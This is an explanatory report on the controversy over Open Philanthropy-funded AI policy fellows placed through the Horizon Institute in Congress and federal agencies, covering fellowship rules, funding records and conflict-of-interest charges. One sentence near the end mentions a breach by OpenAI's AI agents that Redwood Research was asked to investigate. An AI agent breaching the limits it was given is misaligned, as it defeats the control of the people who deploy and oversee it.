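# The dispute over Open Philanthropy-funded AI policy fellows in Washington and its effect on AI advocacy coalitions

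## How outside money came to pay for staff in Congress and federal agencies

Some people who work in congressional offices and federal agencies are paid by universities, scientific societies, companies or charitable foundations instead of the government, usually for a year or two. Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, described more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, agencies and think tanks whose salaries came from one such funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology policy fellows and pays them during their placements. Some AI researchers objected that a billionaire was buying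 influence over legislation, which Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied. Politicians and AI companies later made the same accusation, and the dispute was still going on in 2026. It also bears on whether organisations that all want rules for AI will sign the same letters and support the same bills.

### Why Congress borrows its technical staff

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports for committees, overseen by a board of 12 legislators split evenly between the two parties. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the office closed in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government, when it cost $22 million a year. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology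 team to take over the work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing".

Congress struggles to hire specialists directly because AI companies offer salaries and stock it cannot match. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Aides get much of the information they lack from company briefings. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of that was for AI.

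Fellowships are the other stopgap. An outside organisation recruits a specialist, provides some training in how Congress works and pays the salary, so the host office gets skilled help for free. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs fellowships on behalf of many scientific sponsors, while TechCongress places technologists. TechCongress's 2026 list, *Where They're Serving*, has 15 fellows, ten in the House and five in the Senate, and nine of them have duties that include AI. Their hosts range from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Eric Schmitt on the right. Even Remco Zwetsloot, co-founder of Horizon, which runs a similar scheme, told Bordelon that offices should ideally have their own permanent experts.

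### The route into federal agencies

Federal agencies take on externally funded staff mainly under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). Congress intended the law to strengthen state and local government, and in the early years agencies sent officials to advise mayors and state legislators. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes how the flow of staff reversed within a few years. A 1978 reform opened the program to nonprofits, and agencies now use it mostly to bring in outsiders. By 2022 assignees made up about 12 percent of the National Science Foundation's full-time-equivalent staff.

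GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) explains how an assignment works. The outside organisation must be eligible. Universities are, but a nonprofit has to show from its founding documents that one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Once one agency has certified a nonprofit, other agencies can rely on that certification. The candidate must have held a career position at the organisation for at least 90 days. The agency and the organisation then sign an agreement that sets the duties, the length of the assignment and the division of costs. An assignment can last two years, and the agency may extend it by up to two more.

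Most assignees come "on detail", which means they stay on the home organisation's payroll. The agency may reimburse the organisation for all, some or none of the cost. An agency can instead give the person a temporary appointment and pay the salary itself. The four agencies that GAO examined usually reimbursed all or most of the salary with public money. The Department of Energy asked home organisations to cover at least 15 percent. The controversial assignments are those in which the agency reimburses little or nothing and a donor makes up the difference.

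A detailee counts as a federal employee for ethics purposes. Robert Cusick, then director of the Office of Government Ethics, confirmed in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (2006) that all the executive branch's standards of conduct apply. Criminal law also forbids detailees to take part in matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of the employer that sent them. Because that test concerns financial interests, a nonprofit with strong views on AI regulation but no financial stake in it would probably pass, and the test does not obviously cover a donor who funds the nonprofit.

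In 2022 nobody knew how many assignees there were across the government. Agencies must report those on appointments to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, but they need not report those on detail, and the four agencies used only details. The Department of Energy told GAO it had 53 incoming assignees between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database listed one. GAO recommended that OPM collect the figures, and OPM refused, citing the burden on agencies. Most of the agencies kept good records of their own, so only a government-wide count is missing. Senator Ted Cruz cited the finding in a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024) without mentioning that agencies must report appointments, but the omission makes little difference because agencies seldom use them.

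### The rules for Congress

Bordelon wrote that the IPA also lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill, but the text of the law does not support this. Only a "Federal agency" can receive an assignee, and Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines that term as executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Botanic Garden and the defunct Office of Technology Assessment. The list does not include the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like anything on the list. Fellows in Congress instead serve under the ethics rules of each chamber.

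In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", private money that supplements a member's official allowance. The commission behind the ban wanted a "wall" between official and private funds, according to a 1990 letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). The ethics committee at the time ruled that donated labour breached this separation just as donated money did, but it then made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests.

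An organisation unconnected with the congressional office should run the fellowship programme and be willing to acknowledge its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programme. The office should also not give a fellow duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, apart from what the fellow learns. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll. The Science Committee may take her on for a year if she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. This rule is harder to apply to a charity. A drug company benefits when it makes money, but the manual does not explain whether a foundation "benefits" when Congress adopts a policy it favours.

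The Senate applies a similar educational test, and the supervising senator decides whether a programme passes. Guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) explicitly counts people on foundation fellowships as fellows. Senate rules also keep fellows away from issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry providing such funding", as quoted in *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. A foundation is neither a company nor an industry, so it is also arguable whether this restriction applies to foundation-funded fellows.

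The chambers differ most on disclosure. Under a rule in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, supervisors must report anyone who works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside pay. The reports give the source and amount of the pay, and the public can inspect them. The House had no such requirement and kept no records of its fellows when POGO's Tim Stretton testified to a House committee, some time before the AI dispute. According to his testimony, *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, about 16 percent of the Senate reports filed between 1988 and 2016 did not identify who paid the fellow. One fellow's paperwork gave AAAS as the source when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' association with its own policy aims. A form may therefore name the intermediary and not the original funder, and the same problem arises with a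 fellow whom Horizon pays from an Open Philanthropy grant.

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Outside funding of government staff had drawn objections before anyone criticised Open Philanthropy for it. In March 2022 Politico's Alex Thompson reported on links between Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, summarised the findings. Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff, and had similar arrangements for other staff. The office's lawyers had urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

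Such arrangements could grow easily at the office. Cui and colleagues found that it reported 46 full-time-equivalent posts for fiscal year 2023, while a staff list from October 2022 had 136 names. In its defense, Schmidt Futures called the office "chronically underfunded" and said that several nonprofits had pooled money for fellowships in government.

Winters was unpersuaded, mainly because Schmidt had invested in AI firms, including Rebellion Defense, which built AI to sell to the military. Schmidt had also chaired a national commission on AI that urged Congress to spend far more on AI research, and EPIC had sued to make the commission open its meetings and records. Winters thought that federal policy already put developing AI ahead of protecting people from discrimination and loss of privacy, and that people who stood to profit were helping to set it. He wanted Congress to fund enough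 expertise that agencies would not need outside groups with conflicts of interest.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, also took up the complaint, opening a review of the IPA after a second Politico article reported in December 2022 that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. When the Horizon story broke ten months later, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Bordelon that it was "the same playbook". The comparison is fair as to method, since in both cases a donor paid for staff whom the offices could not afford. The suspected motives differ somewhat. Schmidt's critics pointed to his investments. Open Philanthropy's critics also pointed to ties with AI companies, but much of their anger was about the risks it wanted policymakers to worry about.

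### Open Philanthropy and the two camps

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommends grants, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, pays many of them. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI policy research in Washington. It had given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the think tank launched in 2019. Bordelon described Open Philanthropy's main concern in AI as the long-term threat that future systems might pose to human survival.

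That concern owes much to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its members work on problems such as global poverty and disease. Others argue that because human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable. They consider advanced AI one of the most likely causes. EA had followers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the companies building the most advanced AI systems. Its reputation had been damaged because its most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

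AI safety groups are organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic or extinction risks from advanced AI. Many belong to EA or take Open Philanthropy's money, but not all do. In 2023 several prominent figures on this side favoured requiring companies to get a government licence to develop the most advanced systems.

AI ethics groups focus on harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, surveillance, labour abuse and the concentration of corporate power. In September 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League, Data for Black Lives, the American Civil Liberties Union and the consumer group Public Citizen held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. Many researchers in this camp consider talk of extinction speculative and argue that it takes time away from present dangers. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that Congress rarely legislates on technology and may get only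 one attempt. A spokesman for the RAND Corporation, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, answered that analysts can and should discuss both present and remote dangers. The labels are rough, since plenty of people worry about both.

### Why names on a letter matter

Advocacy groups often show their positions by signing letters and endorsing bills. A sign-on letter is a public letter that one organisation drafts and others sign. A bill endorsement is a statement of support that an organisation gives to a lawmaker, who can then cite it to colleagues and the press. In both cases the list of names may matter more than the text, because a varied list suggests that a proposal has support beyond one faction. Stretton made use of this when he told the House committee that groups across the political spectrum backed most of his recommendations.

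A group that signs a joint statement risks its reputation on words somebody else chose, and readers will associate it with the other signatories. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". According to Bordelon, the signatories included figures at leading AI companies, and the center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. A civil rights group might have declined to sign because it doubted the warning, because it didn't want to appear beside executives whose companies it wanted to see regulated, or because it distrusted the organiser's funding. Readers couldn't tell from the list which reason applied, so it is hard to measure how far money, rather than disagreement, keeps groups apart.

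## What Politico reported in October 2023 and what the records show

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Tax returns and Open Philanthropy's own web pages confirm this central factual claim. They also show much more money than Bordelon reported, but contain little about what the fellows did once they started work.

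### The placements and the evidence for them

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him develop AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had recently proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI with the Republican Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Bordelon also found current or former fellows on the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at several think tanks, including Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND.

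Bordelon drew on documents, interviews, biographies on Horizon's website and photographs. The photographs came from a Senate AI forum in September 2023, a meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers that was closed to the press and the public. At least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, attended. Bordelon also cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among the tasks of fellows in Congress.

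Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides always supervised his fellow. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

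Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". This is plausible, because junior congressional staff do a lot of drafting, but his evidence was a job description and two people's attendance at a meeting. He did not identify any bill text written by a fellow, let alone a provision a fellow had inserted because Open Philanthropy wanted it. He did establish that the fellows had access to the people writing AI legislation.

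Fewer of the first group of fellows worked in Congress than the article might suggest. Open Philanthropy (2022) listed 15 fellows and their hosts in its record of the grant that funded them. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Three went to federal agencies. Two went to the Senate, one to Heinrich's office and one to a Commerce subcommittee. Rounds, Young and Blumenthal are not on the list, so their fellows must have been in a later group.

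### How Horizon began

Remco Zwetsloot described the programme's origins in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, an interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy published in 2023, nearly seven weeks after Bordelon's article. He had trained as a political scientist, spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped to launch CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and recruited staff. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to take on policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical people to programmes that would train them in policy, but he found few.

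Open Philanthropy, which was also CSET's main funder, agreed to try the idea. Zwetsloot had no charity to receive the money, so the first fellowships ran under Open Philanthropy's name. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy in this period and that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon became a legal entity in 2022. Its tax return for that year lists two employees, Zwetsloot and Joan Gass, and a three-person board made up of them and Helen Toner of CSET, who was then also a director of OpenAI.

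### How the fellowship works

The fullest description of the programme is *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the web page Open Philanthropy used in 2022 to recruit fellows for placements starting in 2023. Candidates sent a CV, short answers about their motives and an essay of up to 500 words, and outside advisers helped judge the candidates. Open Philanthropy wanted expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology, and did not expect most fellows to have worked in policy before. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has since taken over selection. Its advertisement for the latest round, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, describes written questions, interviews and short paid work tests.

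Fellows bound for think tanks and federal agencies then trained part-time for ten weeks, mostly online and in the evenings, so that they could keep their jobs. The sessions covered how government institutions work, who the main players are and how to write for policymakers. In that round, fellows bound for Congress instead trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, in sessions run with a partner organisation not named on the page.

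In the matching stage that followed, Horizon staff helped each candidate draw up a shortlist of possible hosts, introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews. The host decided whether to accept the candidate, and anyone who didn't find a host had to leave the programme. Congressional candidates had three weeks to find an office and the others had two months. All 15 members of the first group found hosts. Horizon therefore doesn't assign fellows to offices, though its advice and introductions presumably affect where they end up.

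A placement lasted a year, or six months for recent graduates in junior posts at think tanks. According to the page, fellows could renew once if the host and Open Philanthropy agreed. Fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000, with another $15,000 for health care. For 2026, the salaries were $113,000 and $75,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon kept salaries well below those in industry partly to avoid attracting people who would later refuse a government wage.

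Zwetsloot said that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on, and that Horizon checks in occasionally to offer career advice. He gave examples well outside the debate about catastrophic risk: one fellow audited AI tools for equity, another studied technology infrastructure in Africa, and a third helped the Department of Health and Human Services run its free Covid test and mask programme. He also said that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain a particular policy. This is Horizon's own account, but the congressional offices that replied to Bordelon also said they directed the fellows' work.

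### What the early recruiting documents asked for

Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Bordelon had found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, which said the programme would look at applicants who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023 the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page. Bordelon did not report who removed it or why. Horizon had become a separate organisation by then, which would be an innocent reason to drop a reference to Open Philanthropy's interests.

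Other documents from the time show that the sentence's wording was deliberate. Open Philanthropy's 2022 recruiting page, which is still online with a note that the programme has closed, described the fellowship as a way to help people interested in its "priority areas" test their fit for policy work. The fellowship sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. In a 2021 question-and-answer session on an effective altruism forum (*AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*), Open Philanthropy compared its selection process to those of TechCongress and AAAS, saying it would also pay close attention to "policy fit". But the application form for that first round also asked candidates how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals.

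In its first two rounds, the fellowship openly preferred people who shared its funder's concerns. That is hard to reconcile with a simple denial of screening, unless the denial covers only opinions about how great the dangers are, since being interested in a risk is different from believing it is likely. A programme for AI and biosecurity specialists would also attract people who think about such risks even without that preference.

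### The money, year by year

The first payment was the one Bordelon reported. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, to cover grants to the fellows and some of their hosts, and the cost of running the programme. The Washington Examiner later called this Horizon's seed funding, but Horizon can have received little or none of it, because its tax return attributes its 2022 income to other sources.

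Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, its tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, shows that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation directly paid at least nine of the 15 fellows about $770,000 in all. Two of them worked in the Senate. The fellow in Heinrich's office received $59,025, and the one at the Senate Commerce subcommittee received $85,538. If their supervisors filed the reports that Senate rules require for outside-paid staff, those reports should have listed the foundation as the original funder.

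The three fellows in federal agencies do not seem to be among the individuals the foundation paid. This fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which an agency borrows a person from an eligible organisation. Good Ventures also made two grants of $204,119 each to the Federation of American Scientists for a fellowship on the long-term effects of AI and biosecurity, and these grants may have paid the salaries of some of the agency fellows.

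The much larger payment was a grant of $11,837,990 to Horizon for general support. Later accounts, including the Washington Examiner's, date it to 2023 because Good Ventures' financial year ended that June. But Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of December 2022, according to its 2022 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon's income that year was $11,937,990, exactly $100,000 more than the grant. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a donor list compiled from the givers' tax filings, shows a $100,000 grant in 2022 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy and its affiliates thus appear to have supplied all of Horizon's income in its first year.

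The table combines the totals from Siviq with the donors that Grantable lists.

| Year | Horizon's income | Horizon's spending | Largest donors that fit the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | Good Ventures, $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | Guardian of Angels Foundation, $125,000 |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | National Philanthropic Trust, $7.5 million; Vanguard Charitable, $3.4 million |

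The article understated Horizon's dependence on a single funder. The Good Ventures grant alone made up about 73 percent of everything Horizon received in 2022 and 2023 combined, and it could have covered the full cost of Horizon's work in 2023 with more than $7 million left over. Bordelon had asked about this funding. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows after the first $3 million, calling the number "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon had signed its 2022 return a month before the article came out.

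After that, the donors become harder to identify. The National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable, and the Daffy Charitable Fund, which gave $300,000, all host donor-advised funds. Grants from these charitable accounts appear under the host's name, so the public may never learn who gave the money. If all three grants arrived in calendar 2024, they made up about 86 percent of Horizon's income that year. The records neither show nor rule out that some of this money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. No further grant to Horizon appears under Good Ventures' name through 2024.

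Grantable also lists $6.5 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another host of donor-advised funds. That can't be right, because Good Ventures and its affiliate account for all of Horizon's income that year. The sum is also larger than Horizon's total income in 2023. The foundation probably gave something, because the Washington Examiner also reported "millions" from it, but the amount and year are uncertain.

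Horizon has other donors. An editor's note in The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Grantable lists $25,000 from Amado over two years and nothing under the Lonsdale name, perhaps because that money also came through a donor-advised account. In 2024 the David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave Horizon $75,000, and the US arm of Giving What We Can, an effective altruism charity, gave about $105,000. According to fundsforNGOs, a grant-listing site, Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money. Its publicly identifiable donors are fairly varied, but all except Good Ventures have given small amounts.

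Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another profile built from tax data, lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. It gives no dates, but Horizon reported no grants in 2022, so the payments must have come later. Levine and Zwetsloot cited TechCongress and AAAS to Bordelon as evidence that others fund congressional fellows too. The comparison was accurate, since both programmes are older than Horizon and have many other sponsors, but Horizon's grants mean they are no longer wholly separate from it.

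### Growth since 2023

The fellowship has outlasted the controversy. Founders Pledge's undated evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, counted more than 50 fellows placed, and by the summer of 2025 Horizon was advertising a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. It ended 2024 with assets of $20 million, nearly four years' spending at that year's rate. Horizon can now also fund people well before they qualify for a fellowship, through a part-time online programme offered in 2026. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertised the programme to public affairs students in Wisconsin. Undergraduates who needed a few months of internship funding could apply, as could professionals who needed support for three to twelve months while moving into AI policy.

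Republican offices have taken more fellows than Democratic ones. In the second half of 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as placements at the White House, the Department of Commerce and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The four senators in Bordelon's article were evenly divided between the parties, and neither party has treated the fellows as partisans of the other.

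Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends Horizon to them, found that everyone who had finished the Horizon fellowship had remained in policy or public service, but considered it too early to judge the effect on careers. The Washington Examiner described two fellows who worked on export controls for advanced chips, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to continue in government. Once an office hires a fellow, the government pays the salary and the donor's role ends, as Zwetsloot hoped. The Examiner presented such hiring as a way for Horizon's influence to persist.

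The Examiner also came closer than Bordelon had to connecting a fellow with a particular bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour restricting China's access to such chips, but so do many national security conservatives, and Banks could easily have reached that position without a fellow's help. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

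## The charges against the fellowships and the replies

The critics quoted in Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made four charges: that the fellows had a conflict of interest, that the arrangement hid who was paying, that Open Philanthropy was diverting Congress from harms AI already causes, and that a licensing regime would protect the largest AI companies. Politicians and companies later combined these charges, but each depends on different facts. For example, someone could believe that Moskovitz does not want to profit from AI and still expect licensing to entrench OpenAI.

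### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of POGO told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. His case against the Horizon fellows has three premises: Open Philanthropy pays them through Horizon, they help congressional offices with AI policy, and Open Philanthropy has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which any serious AI law would affect. The first two hold for most of the fellows Bordelon found in Congress, although Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Whether the third holds depends on what those ties were.

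Open Philanthropy's tie to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, began with a recommended grant of $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety and help shape policy discussions if very powerful AI began to look close. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

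Moskovitz also had a business connection to OpenAI. In 2016 OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and by 2023 Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both companies.

The links to Anthropic were closer. The Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and in 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company. When Bordelon's article appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has acknowledged a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors.

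Some of these links have since ended. Matheny left the trust in December 2023. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser had stepped down from its board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, however, had joined Anthropic by early 2025.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Bordelon it was "misguided" to think that the organisation, its funders or its grantees had financial motives. He said that the 2017 grant supported work on AI safety and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to charity, to make advanced AI safer, and that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Levine was right that the grant bought no equity, but calling it support for safety work is a little generous, because Open Philanthropy gave it as general support to an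 organisation that, by its own account, mostly worked on advancing AI research.

These replies address motive, but a conflict of interest doesn't require a bad motive. A judge who owns shares in a company recuses herself from its cases, however honest she is. In 2023 Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic while his foundation's money paid for people working on AI policy in Congress. Stretton was right that the funder had a conflict of interest.

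It is less clear that the fellows themselves had a financial interest in AI companies, since nobody has reported that they owned any part of one. Stretton also told Bordelon that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That overstates the case, because Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, although its main donor had invested in an AI company. The description better fits Richard Blumenthal's fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that people who have worked for big AI companies don't necessarily support them, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

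Stretton's broader rule, that fellows shouldn't work on anything in which their funder has a policy interest, would also restrict fellows from other programs besides Horizon. The scientific societies that sponsor fellows through AAAS have policy interests too, often in the subjects their fellows know best. An office that followed the rule strictly would have to keep many of its fellows from doing the work it took them on to do.

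Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic stake in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) said the stake was reportedly worth about $500 million and that Moskovitz had transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), citing a spokesperson's statement to The New York Times, said the stake went to an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid personal profit. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public that November. If the nonprofit kept the shares, they are probably worth several times as much now.

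The transfer removes most of Moskovitz's personal conflict of interest, though it came two years after the article. An institutional interest remains, because a nonprofit that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Nobody has named this nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds AI policy work.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, extended the worry to the whole field, arguing that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her example was Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a breach by OpenAI's AI agents. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Anthropic's founders alone have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the stock market listing price.

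In an interview with Smith (2026) for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the suggestion that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation". His denial is fair to Coefficient's past, since most of its money came from a Facebook fortune. It will be harder to defend if Anthropic's founders and staff become major donors, as Smith expected.

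Only cases in which Anthropic's profits conflicted with AI safety could provide evidence about motive. Licensing may have been such a case in 2023. Matheny recommended it to Congress, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. Altman wanted licensing too, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz partly owned Anthropic, yet experts with Open Philanthropy money promoted a policy that Clark had spoken against, which is modest evidence against a financial motive.

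Supporting export controls on advanced chips doesn't show whether someone was motivated by national security or by Anthropic's revenue, since either concern alone could lead a person to support them. The Washington Examiner reported that Ben Buchanan, a researcher on loan to the Biden White House from the Georgetown think tank CSET, helped design the controls and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The government also reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so no donor was paying for his time.

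### Concealment

The fellows' money came from Open Philanthropy, but they carried Horizon's name. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that funding them through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI firms. He compared it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, using an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

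Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy a more ordinary explanation of Horizon's origins. He said the plan had always been to create a separate nonprofit with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders, and that Horizon's fundraising policy says the organization works independently of its donors.

Early on, Open Philanthropy did little to hide its part. It recruited the first fellows under its own name, published a list of them with their hosts, and said in an FAQ on its website that it got most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Bordelon had not used the word "covertly", and it doesn't fit an organisation that had put the fellows' names and employers online.

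Still, Horizon's independence does not answer Skaggs's request for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. A senator's constituents may have no idea who a fellow's donor is, even if the donor does not direct the fellow's work. Neither organisation had been very open with Bordelon about money. A reader who would want to know that AIPAC was paying a senator's adviser on Israel has the same reason to want to know who is paying the adviser on AI. This is true even though AIPAC and Open Philanthropy are not much alike. AIPAC lobbies for a definite set of policies, while Open Philanthropy has broader concerns and also spends heavily on global health and animal welfare.

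The public can trace less of Horizon's funding to its source than in 2022, because most of the large gifts since then have come through donor-advised funds. Horizon reportedly refuses corporate money, but that would not exclude gifts from a company's founders or staff. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, including Daffy, to help employees give to charity. Daffy's fund gave to Horizon in 2024, but the money could have come from anyone with a Daffy account.

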